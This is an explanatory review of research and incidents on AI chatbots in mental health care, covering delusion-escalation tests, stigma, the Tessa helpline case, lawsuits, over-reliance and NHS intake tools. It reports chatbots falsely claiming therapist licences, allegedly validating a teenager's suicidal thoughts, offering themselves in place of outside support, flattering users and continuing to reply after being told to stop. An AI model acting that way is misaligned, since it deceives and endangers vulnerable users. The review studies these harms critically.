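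In November and December 2025, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from an invented user who is isolated, sleeps badly and gradually becomes psychotic (*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, 2026). Four psychology students rated how each model interpreted his messages. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 began to treat them as signs of illness by day 6, the two versions of GPT-5.1 on days 7 and 14, and GPT-4o on day 22. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Sonnet 4 never did.

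Both versions of GPT-5.1 recognised the illness, but neither ever suggested that the user take a break from the chatbot, and both offered themselves as his support instead. By contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5 treated him as ill by day 3 and recommended stepping away on 28 of the 30 days, which might put off someone who is merely stressed. Each model had only one conversation, and the user's messages stayed the same whatever the model wrote, whereas a real person might have seen a doctor after a good reply on day 6.

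None of this proves that a chatbot can make a healthy person psychotic. Becoming ill may itself lead people to talk to chatbots more. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* (Hudon, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence as preliminary, with many case reports and one-off surveys, and cautions against treating it as proof that AI is an independent cause of mental illness.

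### Stigma towards some diagnoses

In a second experiment, Moore and colleagues gave the models 72 short descriptions of fictional people with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or ordinary troubles. They asked questions from a US survey of public attitudes, such as whether the model would be willing to work closely with the person or live next door. GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers 38% of the time and the largest Llama model 75%. Most models showed more stigma towards schizophrenia and alcohol dependence than towards depression, and none showed any towards people with ordinary troubles. Every model gave a stigmatising answer every time it was asked about having someone with alcohol dependence marry into the family.

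The models probably learned these attitudes from text in which people link addiction and psychosis with danger. Whether a chatbot would accept a patient marrying into its family isn't a question that arises in care, and multiple-choice answers may not predict what a model does in conversation. But the same assumptions could affect its advice. If a chatbot associates schizophrenia with violence, it might tell a patient's sister to keep away from him when he most needs her.

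*Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (Sankar, Nafar and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, and asked them to write out their reasoning. The more capable Claude model chose fewer stigmatising answers, but its reasoning did not improve in the same way. One model accepted a woman with depression marrying into the family because her condition was treatable, which implies that she would be less welcome if it weren't.

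Telling a model to act as a therapist led to more stigmatising reasoning. In that role, models tended to treat ordinary worries as symptoms, although Claude Opus 4.5 did this much less than the others. The researchers work for BetterHelp, which sells online sessions with human therapists, and their main count of stigmatising statements includes quite mild ones. Claude Opus 4.5 also judged the models' reasoning, including its own, though its judgments agreed closely with human ratings on a sample of 100.

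### Sound advice for the wrong patient

Some advice helps people with one condition and harms people with another. A clinician tries to find out which condition a patient has before giving advice, but a chatbot often has only what the user chose to type.

For *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) wrote 19 cases, each in three versions, as a clinician, a relative or the patient might describe it. They asked 41 models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, for recommendations and collected 35,055 answers. They used no answer key because experts disagree about many treatments, so the audit can't give an error rate.

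Many of the answers were sensible. The models told patients and relatives to consult a professional 95% of the time. Of 541 answers that mentioned benzodiazepines (addictive sedatives) for anxiety, all but two warned about dependence, set a time limit or made clear that the drugs were not a first choice.

When patients asked about medication for binge-eating disorder, the models recommended the stimulant lisdexamfetamine in 79% of answers. It is the only drug US regulators have approved for the condition, but it carries significant risks for people with bulimia, anorexia or bipolar disorder. The models rated it a poor choice for all three, so they distinguished the conditions well when the description was clear. But a real user with bulimia might write only that she can't stop eating at night, and leave out the vomiting out of shame. Flathers and colleagues did not test whether the models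 could recognise bulimia from such a message.

### Tessa and the eating disorders helpline

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, ran a helpline for more than two decades. Paid staff and volunteers listened to people with eating disorders and their families and helped them find treatment. In March 2023, days after the staff voted to unionize, NEDA told them it would close the helpline. It said calls had become more serious and exposed it to legal risk, and denied that the union was the reason. NEDA would instead direct people to other resources, including a chatbot called Tessa.

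Tessa had been running alongside the helpline, delivering a short scripted course on body image meant to prevent eating disorders. In a randomised trial with about 700 women, it had reduced concerns about weight and shape more than a waiting list did. The trial was reasonable evidence that Tessa could deliver its course, but no evidence that it could do the helpline's job of talking to a frightened mother or someone who was already seriously ill. NEDA said that Tessa was not a replacement for the helpline, but the chatbot would remain available after callers lost access to the helpline's staff.

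At the end of May, the activist Sharon Maxwell, who had previously had an eating disorder, reported that Tessa had advised her to lose weight, count calories and weigh herself regularly. This advice can make anorexia worse, though a doctor might give it to a patient with obesity. NEDA took Tessa down within about a day, and Iftikhar and colleagues cite the case as an early warning about replacing human experts with chatbots. The helpline still closed, leaving people who had relied on it without either service.

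Cass, which operated Tessa, had added a generative AI feature that answered questions, and NEDA said it had never approved the change. The trial had tested the scripted Tessa, so its results could not show how the altered version would behave.

### False licences and two lawsuits

Iftikhar and colleagues describe a character on Character.ai, called Therapist, that had taken part in 40.1 million conversations. It claimed to be a licensed counsellor trained in CBT, while a small notice at the bottom of the page told users to treat everything the character said as fiction.

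Users of the site can write a description of a character, and the model generates what that character would plausibly say. The chatbot probably claims to have a licence because therapists in stories have one. A real licence lets a patient look up the therapist's name and complain to a licensing board.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after using Character.ai intensely for months, and his mother sued the company. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026), an analysis of a bill on AI in psychotherapy, she alleges that a chatbot falsely claimed to have been a licensed therapist since 1999. Character.ai and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court has decided whether the allegations are true.

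The committee also describes a lawsuit by the parents of an autistic boy in Texas. They allege that a fictional psychologist on the same site encouraged his resentment of them by suggesting he had been robbed of his childhood.

The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide in April 2025 at age 16, are suing OpenAI. They allege that over several months ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from seeking his family's help and gave him information that contributed to his death. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The case was still pending in July 2026, according to the committee.

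### Human therapists make mistakes too

Defenders of chatbots can reply that therapists also miss suicidal patients, hold prejudices and give bad advice. In Moore and colleagues' test, 7% of the therapists' replies were inappropriate. *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, a systematic review, describes a study in which models judged possible replies to suicidal people. Lower scores meant closer agreement with experts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 36.7, better than trained mental health professionals, and GPT-4o scored 45.7, about the same as counsellors with a master's degree. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 54.5, about the same as untrained school staff. However, judging a reply that someone else has written is easier than noticing the danger.

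A careless therapist endangers their own patients, while a bad update to a popular model can reach hundreds of millions of people within days. A good update can spread just as fast, an advantage that no reform of human training can match.

Another reply is that the incidents don't show how often chatbots do harm, because news reports cover tragedies but rarely the conversations that did no harm or helped. Hudon and colleagues mention a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika, in which a small group reported that the chatbot had interrupted their suicidal thoughts.

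*Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* reports that about 49,000 people died by suicide in the United States in 2023. Pew found that 44% of US adults use ChatGPT. If those users die by suicide at the average rate, a rough estimate is that more than 21,000 of them would do so each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, and some would inevitably have discussed their feelings with it.

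But the missing denominator isn't evidence that chatbots are safe. If ChatGPT raised its users' risk by 1%, it would cause more than 200 extra deaths a year, and nobody would notice them in the national total. In *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*, the National Academy of Medicine's account of a January 2026 expert panel, the psychiatrist John Torous notes that researchers have neither a list of harms caused by AI nor methods to measure them.

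In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares amounted to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. The estimates count users who may be in crisis, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them.

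OpenAI also reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were difficult, so the failure rate in ordinary ones is probably lower than 9%. Applying 9% to the 1.2 million users, which gives about 108,000 people a week, would therefore probably overstate how many people the model fails.

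### What a fair comparison would need

To compare how often chatbots and therapists make mistakes, researchers would need to test both on the same cases and use the same judges. They could use simulated patients like those in *VERA-MH* (2026), an evaluation in which a language model plays users with suicidal thoughts. Clinicians who did not know which replies came from a chatbot could then record missed risks and harmful advice. If therapists missed the suicide risk in 7% of conversations and the chatbot in 10%, researchers would need about 1,350 conversations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

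To estimate how often chatbots and therapists make mistakes in practice, researchers would also need a random sample of actual conversations, including long ones, from developers and from therapists whose patients agreed to be recorded. Complaints to licensing boards can't replace this sample because many patients never complain.

Comparing outcomes is much harder. Heavy users of chatbots may have been more distressed to begin with, so researchers would need to know how ill people were beforehand, what other care they had and what happened to them later. Developers could randomly choose which users receive a safer model first, although this would compare two chatbots rather than a chatbot with a therapist. If the suicide rate were 15 per 100,000 a year, researchers would need to follow about 11 million people in each group for a year to detect a 10% difference. The largest developers have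 enough users, but independent researchers would need permission to link those users' accounts to death records.

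## Can patients and clinicians come to rely on AI too much?

Over-reliance means trusting or using an AI system more than its abilities or the user's interests justify. It builds up over weeks, even if every reply is sensible. A patient may stop trying to cope with distress on their own, or stop turning to other people. A clinician may stop checking the software's work, or lose the skill to do it herself.

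### A reassurance cycle

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have intrusive thoughts, called obsessions, and do things to relieve the anxiety these cause, called compulsions. Asking for reassurance can be a compulsion. For the woman who fears that she ran someone over on the way home, a cycle with a chatbot might go like this:

1. She feels a bump in the road and thinks she may have hit a cyclist. Her anxiety shoots up.
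2. She describes the bump to a chatbot, which replies that it was almost certainly a pothole.
3. Her anxiety drops within seconds. The relief rewards her for asking, so she is more likely to ask next time. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement.
4. The doubt returns, because she forgot to mention that it was dark. She asks again and gets an answer that covers the dark as well.
5. She goes to bed without finding out that the anxiety would have faded by itself, or that she could bear not knowing. The next bump frightens her just as much.

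The best-supported psychological treatment for OCD, exposure and response prevention, interrupts the cycle before she asks. She drives the same road without checking or seeking reassurance. She expects the uncertainty to be unbearable but finds that she can bear it. According to current theory, this surprise creates a new memory of safety that competes with the old fear.

Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, argue that chatbots can interfere with this learning by removing what they call therapeutic friction, the discomfort, delay and uncertainty that the patient needs to experience. Her husband might answer twice and then tire of it, and a therapist can teach him to stop. A chatbot answers immediately, sounds confident, and will rephrase its answer until it fits her exact fear.

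Zaboski and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether reassurance from AI weakens exposure treatment. They point out that a person who always answered instantly and with certainty would do the same damage, and that a chatbot that hedges should do less. They propose extending the usual method to the chatbot. The patient might start by allowing herself one question, without rephrasing it, then make small decisions before consulting the chatbot, and later make them without consulting it at all. This may send her to search engines or back to her husband, so the therapist has to plan for that.

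The same cycle can spread to everyday decisions. *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (Armstrong, 2026) describes "Hailey", a woman in her mid-20s with generalised anxiety disorder and depression. In 2024 her boss suggested that staff use ChatGPT for emails to customers. Two years later she was using it for about 90% of her professional emails, often asking "How about now?" after each revision. She also uploaded text messages to find out whether a new partner was losing interest, and asked it to predict whether graduate schools would accept her. The predictions made her more distressed, but she found it hard to stop.

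Hailey knew that chatbots tend to flatter, so she told ChatGPT not to sugarcoat its answers. Then she asked, "Are you just saying that?" At university she had written essays easily without AI. Now, she told her therapist, "I just stare at the screen and can't write a sentence." When asked whether she had lost the skill or the confidence, she decided it was mostly the confidence.

Nobody tested Hailey's writing, and a single case can't show that ChatGPT caused the change. She had doubted her own judgment and sought reassurance from others long before she used ChatGPT. She kept her job and her friends throughout, so a clinician looking only for obvious impairment could have missed the problem.

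### Products that keep people talking

*Engagement-Optimized Care* followed 18 US adults who already used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. Most had started with practical tasks such as drafting emails and drifted into personal matters, often without noticing. Eight kept diaries for four weeks, recording sessions lasting 15 minutes to four hours. One man who cut back after using a chatbot for hours at a time noticed "a little bit of withdrawal" and felt that his use was an addiction.

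Several participants thought the products were designed to keep them talking. The chatbots kept ending their replies with another question, and one replied even after a user ordered it to stop. The study argues that companies optimise chatbots for engagement, so the qualities that make them comforting also make them hard to stop using. But it accepts that some of these qualities may emerge from training without anyone planning them, and users' suspicions are weak evidence of what a company intended.

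The commercial incentive is also less simple for chatbot companies than for social media companies, which earn more from advertising the longer people stay. When subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, each extra hour of use adds to the company's computing costs, but subscribers who feel attached to the chatbot are less likely to cancel.

Companies may end up with flattering products simply by giving people what they prefer. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly about a personal problem with three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o. One version agreed with the user, one was neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the agreeable one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the other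 participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

However, emotionally engaging products are not always unusually habit-forming. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games were more habit-forming than the AI companion.

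Users who grow attached to a chatbot can also be hurt by company decisions they have no say in. One participant in *Engagement-Optimized Care* had spent months building a romantic persona in ChatGPT, and felt that OpenAI had "lobotomized" the persona when it withdrew GPT-4o. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) cites interviews with 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that had shut down. They compared the loss to the death of a loved one, and some tried to rebuild their companion in another app.

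### The OpenAI and MIT studies

In early 2025, researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies of ChatGPT and emotional well-being. In one, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used software to look for emotional content in more than 3 million conversations, without any person reading them. They compared very heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode with randomly chosen voice users, and surveyed 4,076 people from the two groups.

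Heavy users' conversations contained more signs of emotional involvement, such as seeking support. Heavy users were also slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority in either group did. Most of the users studied talked to ChatGPT about neutral or practical matters, but a small number accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. An average across all users would therefore give little information about the people most at risk.

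The second study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), was a randomised experiment with 981 adults who agreed to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they chose, which made nine groups. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with harmful consequences.

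By the end of the study, participants were on average slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers accounted for their starting scores.

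This last result attracted the most concern, but it did not come from the randomised part of the experiment. The researchers assigned each person a format and topic, but participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum. A breakup in the second week, for example, might have made someone lonelier and also led them to talk to ChatGPT more.

The researchers randomly assigned the type of topic and whether people used text or voice, but neither made much difference to loneliness. Personal topics left people slightly lonelier than a free choice of topic, but less dependent on the chatbot. Voice users ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time on the chatbot. But voice also led people to use it for longer, 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice compared with 4.4 by text, so comparing people with equal times partly undoes the random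 assignment. All these differences in loneliness were tiny, with coefficients of 0.04 or less. Diel and colleagues interpret the experiment as showing that the assigned conditions had no significant effect.

The experiment also provides little evidence about very heavy use, such as talking to a chatbot for four hours at a stretch. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes.

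### Do chatbots make people lonely?

Most studies of dependence survey people only once, so they can't show whether chatbots make people lonely or lonely people use chatbots more. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a study in which young adults who used AI for emotional support were more depressed and anxious, while those who used it for learning were less so. This could be because unhappy people look for support, but the support could also be making them worse.

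Following people over time can show whether poor mental health or dependence on AI came first. Diel and colleagues describe a study that questioned 3,843 adolescents twice. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. However, Diel and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 21 papers that found effects in both directions between loneliness and chatbot use.

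The longest study seems more worrying. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.ai users, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it intensively at the start tended to still do so at the second survey. Those who were heavily engaged at that point spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

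The links are weak, though. In standard deviations, the coefficient from intensity of use to in-person contact was −0.17, and the one from in-person contact to well-being was about 0.14. Multiplying them gives the size of the whole path:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

If one user is one standard deviation more intensively engaged than another, this path accounts for a difference in well-being of about 0.02 standard deviations. Users' initial engagement did not directly predict their well-being a year later.

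Zhang and colleagues also measured later chatbot use, in-person contact and later well-being in the same survey. A user whose friends had moved away might turn to Character.ai because she had fewer people to see, and the results would look the same as if using the chatbot had led her to see fewer people. Nearly two thirds of the original participants did not take part in the follow-up and may have fared differently from those who did.

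Random assignment can establish the direction of cause and effect, but only for whatever the researchers assign. In the trial with word games, the companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on people's relationships. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 1,364 US adults, some of whom discussed personal dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o in 12 sessions over three weeks. People assigned to the agreeable version rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among those assigned to the neutral version, though they spent just as much time with other people.

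The likely reason is that friends seemed less understanding in comparison with the agreeable chatbot. With the neutral chatbot, people felt more understood by the humans in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. With the agreeable one, the gap was 0.13 points. The experiment compared two kinds of chatbot, so it shows an effect of flattery, not of chatbots in general. The researchers also chose dilemmas in which the user was considering something unwise, where agreement could do the most harm.

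Some lonely people may benefit from AI companions. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study that linked using them to higher well-being, most strongly among lonely people. That study also leaves cause and effect unclear. It may make companions look more helpful than they are, because lonely people who are coping well may be more willing to try something new.

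On balance, the evidence that distressed people turn to chatbots is stronger than the evidence that chatbots make people lonely. Any average effect on loneliness over a few weeks is probably small. A direct test would recruit people who already use companion chatbots for hours a day and ask a randomly chosen half to cut down for several months. If that half became less lonely than the other, heavy use was probably part of the cause.

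### Putting off treatment

Chatbots might also delay treatment. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 592 people discussed a personal problem with an agreeable or a neutral chatbot and then imagined raising it with someone close to them. Those who used the agreeable chatbot felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough, and expected it would take more effort to make the other person understand. Both effects were small.

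The experiment covered friends, partners and relatives, not treatment. If people feel the same way about symptoms, some will put off calling a therapist, but in the Mexican trial, access to an app made women more likely to seek care. To measure delay directly, researchers would have to randomly give some people with new symptoms access to a chatbot and record when each person first saw a professional.

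### What counts as dependence

Estimates of how many people depend on AI vary with the questionnaire. Diel and colleagues found that researchers mostly adapt scales for smartphone or internet addiction, or write their own, and that nobody has properly validated either kind. In one survey they cite, 76% of 1,000 users showed light to moderate dependence. A figure that high suggests that the scale counts a lot of ordinary use as dependence.

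Some scales may also fail to distinguish emotional dependence from practical dependence. A translator who would struggle to meet her deadlines without ChatGPT and a widower who feels panicky when the app is down could both agree that they "need" it, but only the widower has a problem that a therapist could treat.

Zaboski and colleagues are developing a clinical interview about chatbot use. It rates emotional reliance, reassurance and checking, the belief that the chatbot has a mind, trust in it as an authority, and displacement, meaning what the patient has given up for it. The interviewer records hours of use, but they don't count toward the score, so someone who uses a chatbot heavily but has given up nothing scores zero for displacement. The researchers have not yet shown that the five categories are distinct or that two interviewers would score the same patient alike.

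### When clinicians stop checking

Over-reliance among clinicians can take the form of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated aid over one's own judgment. Suppose a triage tool wrongly rates a patient as low-risk, although his notes record that he has started giving away his belongings. His clinician would have noticed this detail if she had read the notes without the tool. After seeing the rating, she skims them and agrees with it, even though she still has the skill to catch the mistake.

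An invented example shows why automation bias is easy to overlook. Suppose a clinician working alone misjudges 100 patients in 1,000, and a tool wrongly rates 50. If she checks its ratings carefully, she catches 60% of its mistakes and never overrules a correct rating. But among patients unlike those its developers tested it on, the tool wrongly rates 200 in 1,000.

| How the clinician works | Mistakes per 1,000 familiar patients | Mistakes per 1,000 unfamiliar patients |
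| --- | --- | --- |
| Without the tool | 100 | 100 |
| Accepts every rating | 50 | 200 |
| Checks every rating | 20 | 80 |

With the kinds of patients the clinic usually sees, a clinician who accepts every rating from the tool still makes half as many mistakes as she would alone. Neither she nor her manager therefore has an obvious reason to worry. Her reliance on the tool becomes a problem when the clinic starts to see different kinds of patients, or when an update makes the tool worse.

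When an AI tool makes fewer mistakes, therapists can find it harder to keep checking its drafts. If one draft in 20 contains a serious mistake, a therapist who reads 20 drafts a week finds about one a week and stays alert. If the rate is one in 1,000, she can go nearly a year without seeing one. Clinics could measure how much therapists check by occasionally planting a mistake in a draft and counting how many notice it, then removing any missed mistake before it reaches a patient's record.

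### Writing notes as thinking

Deskilling happens when professionals lose a skill because they let a machine do the work. Kabrel and colleagues, who favour AI in supervised care, raise this concern about one of its least controversial uses, drafting session notes. They argue that writing notes is partly a way of reflecting on the session. If software writes the notes, the therapist only approves them.

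A therapist writing up a session might remember that her patient changed the subject when his brother came up, realise that he did the same thing two weeks ago, and decide to ask him about it. If an AI drafts the note instead, it might accurately say "discussed family relationships", and she could sign it in ten seconds without making the connection.

But a therapist writing her eighth note at nine in the evening may not reflect much. Software with the full transcript could also pick up on the brother if she had forgotten him. As a compromise, Kabrel and colleagues suggest that the software pick out key moments from the session and the therapist use them to think about the case. They also warn that reviewing and correcting drafts takes time. In general medicine, AI documentation may reduce burnout but has so far had only modest effects on measured productivity.

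There is limited evidence that relying on AI would make therapists lose skill. Kabrel and colleagues rely on preliminary research into cognitive offloading, which means handing mental work to a tool. Diel and colleagues reviewed 15 articles on the subject, but most were about academic or general cognitive tasks, not clinical work. Experiments suggest that people who hand a task to a chatbot do worse on later tasks without it. Results for critical thinking conflict, and when the review was written, nobody had studied long-term effects. In one study, people got worse at the task but better at checking the AI's output, which may be the more useful skill if the AI is always available.

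To show that using AI weakens therapists' skills, researchers would have to test how well therapists assess recorded cases unaided, give a randomly chosen half of the therapists AI help for a year, and then retest everyone without it.

Trainees are the bigger worry, because they could come to depend on AI for a skill they never developed. Hailey could remind herself that she used to write good essays. Armstrong suggests that starting to use ChatGPT earlier might have harmed her competence as well as her confidence. A student therapist who has only edited AI-written notes has no earlier notes of her own to compare them with, and her supervisor may find it hard to tell which ideas in the notes are hers.

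### When reliance becomes excessive

Relying on a useful tool, such as glasses or a calendar, is not harmful in itself. Zaboski and colleagues expect that most patients who use AI, even heavily, will not have a problem with it. They warn therapists against taking away useful help, since a patient who finishes treatment unable to draft an email "has only traded one impairment for another". *Engagement-Optimized Care* adds that apparent over-reliance may reflect a lack of other support, and that for most participants the chatbot filled gaps and did not replace anyone.

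Cohen argues in Psychiatric Times that chatbots' constant validation erodes people's ability to tolerate discomfort, so patients may arrive in therapy expecting quick answers. This is one therapist's opinion, but it suggests that whether someone can still manage without the chatbot is a better test of overreliance than how many hours they use it.

The most telling sign of overreliance is probably how a patient decides to stop using AI. Zaboski and colleagues suggest that someone using it as an aid stops when the task is finished, while someone using it for reassurance stops when she feels certain. A patient who asks for help planning an exposure exercise and then does it is using AI as an aid, but if she revises the plan eleven times until it feels right, she is performing a compulsion, even though the content is therapeutic.

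Reliance is also excessive if a person keeps using AI despite knowing it makes her feel worse, as Hailey did, or gives up friends or treatment for it. Hudon and colleagues similarly judge AI use by its motives and its effects on a patient's life, without assuming that it is harmful. Saving time may be worth losing a little practice at writing emails, but using AI is not worth losing the ability to sit through an anxious evening for someone whose illness consists largely of that inability.

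The standard should be stricter for a clinician, because her mistakes can harm someone else. It matters little if she can no longer format an insurance letter by hand. But however good the AI's record has been, she relies on it too much if she signs summaries she couldn't have corrected or can't assess a suicidal patient when the system is down.

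## Does AI do more good when a clinician is in charge?

The case for using AI as a clinician's tool rests partly on the failures of chatbots used without a clinician. Those failures don't show that a clinician would have prevented them, or that AI helps patients who already have a clinician. Most studies of AI in human care compare that care with and without AI. The argument for supervision depends on comparing the same AI with and without a clinician, which few studies do.

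### Care outside the therapy hour

Kabrel and colleagues offer the broadest plan for supervised AI. Someone awake for 16 hours a day has 112 waking hours a week, and weekly therapy takes up about one of them. In their example, a patient spends three months on a waiting list, three in weekly therapy and six in aftercare. Her therapist is with her for about 13 of the year's roughly 5,800 waking hours. Kabrel and colleagues want to use AI in the remaining time, when most patients now get little or no help.

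| Stage | What the AI would do | What the responsible person would do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prevention and screening | Teach stress management through school, workplace or health apps; ask about symptoms around a GP visit | A GP or care coordinator reads the reports that the AI flags and decides whether to refer the person |
| Waiting list | Offer exercises, explain what therapy involves and track symptoms | An intake coordinator responds to alerts when scores cross a threshold; the therapist reads a summary before the first session |
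| Between sessions | Guide homework and organise the patient's reflections | The therapist reads a weekly summary before each session |
| After treatment | Check for signs of relapse and remind the patient of skills that helped | A care coordinator reads summaries that flag deterioration |

Oversight is weakest after treatment ends, because a discharged patient may no longer have a therapist, and the coordinator who reads the summary may never have met the patient.

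The plan has some indirect support. Patients who learn beforehand what therapy involves engage with it better, those who do more homework tend to improve more, and aftercare reduces relapse. But most of this evidence comes from studies of help provided by people or simpler software, and an AI version might not work as well. Kabrel and colleagues call for trials at every stage, yet they conclude that a health system with AI would be "demonstrably" better than one without, which is more than the existing studies can support.

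### AI intake in the NHS

The largest studies come from NHS Talking Therapies, England's public programme for anxiety and depression. Some of its services have a chatbot called Limbic Access on their websites. It checks eligibility, collects referral details, and then offers questions about symptoms, including the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire. About 97% of users answer these questions. The answers go into the patient's record, and a clinician still carries out the assessment.

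*Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* (Rollwage, Habicht and colleagues, 2023) compared 21,568 patients who came through a chatbot with 43,294 who used other routes, such as a phone call, a web form or a GP. All entered the services of one provider, Everyturn, between November 2021 and August 2022. Several of the researchers developed the chatbot and sell it through their company, Limbic.

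| Outcome | Through the chatbot | By other routes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of clinical assessment | 41.6 minutes | 54.4 minutes |
| Wait for assessment | 15.2 days | 17.4 days |
| Wait for treatment | 75.6 days | 80.6 days |
| Dropped out | 21.9% | 26.7% |
| Moved to a different level of treatment | 5.8% | 10.5% |
| Recovered, among those who finished treatment | 58% | 27.4% |

The shorter assessments are easy to believe, because clinicians already had the questionnaire scores when they started and the provider used those scores to book shorter slots for milder cases. The shorter wait for assessment probably came from letting patients book online, which doesn't require AI.

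It is much harder to believe that the chatbot explains the recovery figures. A better-informed first appointment is unlikely to double the recovery rate. Patients chose their own route, and those who chose the chatbot were somewhat less ill. The researchers adjusted for severity but had no data on the age, ethnicity or other characteristics of patients who came by other routes.

A comparison among the chatbot's users suggests that they were more likely to recover anyway, and that this self-selection matters a lot. A few users skipped the extra questions, so their clinicians received only the basic referral details. Of these users, 46.9% recovered, almost 20 percentage points more than patients who came by other routes. The extra information can't explain that gap. At most, it could explain the further 12-point difference between these users and those who answered everything, 58.7% of whom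 recovered. The estimate is rough, because only 153 patients who skipped the questions finished treatment.

Rollwage and colleagues reply that another study found that providers that adopted the chatbot had higher overall recovery rates than similar providers that didn't. This is better evidence, because patients' choice of route can't raise a provider's overall recovery rate. However, providers that adopt new software may be improving in other ways too.

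Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment*, also compared whole services, 14 with the chatbot and 14 without. The researchers worked for Limbic, and the study wasn't randomised. Sin (2024), in an independent commentary, *An AI chatbot for talking therapy referrals*, reports that self-referrals rose by 15% at services with the chatbot and by 6% at the others. At the services with the chatbot, self-referrals rose by 29% among people from ethnic minorities and by 179% among non-binary people, though the number of non-binary people referring themselves was probably small to begin with.

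Some patients said they liked not having to deal with a person, but Sin points out that the ordinary web form didn't involve one either. She also asks what happened to the extra patients after referral, and warns that the chatbot may only move the bottleneck to a later stage.

A rough calculation shows how that could happen. Suppose a service normally gets 1,000 referrals a month. With the increases above, it would get 1,150 with the chatbot and 1,060 without it, a difference of 90. If a third of the 1,150 used the chatbot and each saved a clinician 12.7 minutes, the service would gain about 81 hours a month. Assessing the 90 extra patients would take 62 of those hours. If half of these patients then had six one-hour sessions each, they would need 270 hours of therapy, but the service would have only 19 hours left. The chatbot would still help people who might never have applied, but without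 more therapists it would also lengthen the queue for treatment.

### Homework between sessions

Limbic also makes Limbic Care, an app that turns CBT homework into a conversation. Habicht, Dina and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement*, followed 244 patients in group CBT at five NHS services. Clinicians led the sessions, assigned the exercises and offered everyone the app, which ran on GPT-4 at the time. In all, 150 patients used it, and the other 94 used ordinary worksheets.

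The dropout rate was 23 percentage points lower among app users, and the proportion who reliably recovered was 21 points higher. These differences are remarkable for a homework app, but the app may not have caused them, because patients chose whether to use it. Someone who downloads an app in the first week of therapy may already be keener on therapy. Only 19% of the app group were still using it in week six. Patients who completed more exercises were less likely to drop out, but this may be because people who leave therapy also tend to stop doing their homework.

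*Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) is the published version of the randomised trial that tested the same app without a clinician. Anxiety scores fell by 2.5 points with the app and 3.1 with workbooks, while depression scores fell by 2.7 in both groups. App users who chose to do its guided sessions saw a larger drop in anxiety than those who didn't. If the researchers had compared only these two sets of app users, they might have concluded that the app worked better than it did.

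Limbic Care may need a therapist to be effective, since a therapist can assign the right exercise and ask about it the following week. But patients in the study with a therapist also chose the app, so either factor could explain the difference between the two studies' results. Researchers could separate the two explanations by randomly assigning whole therapy groups to the app or to worksheets.

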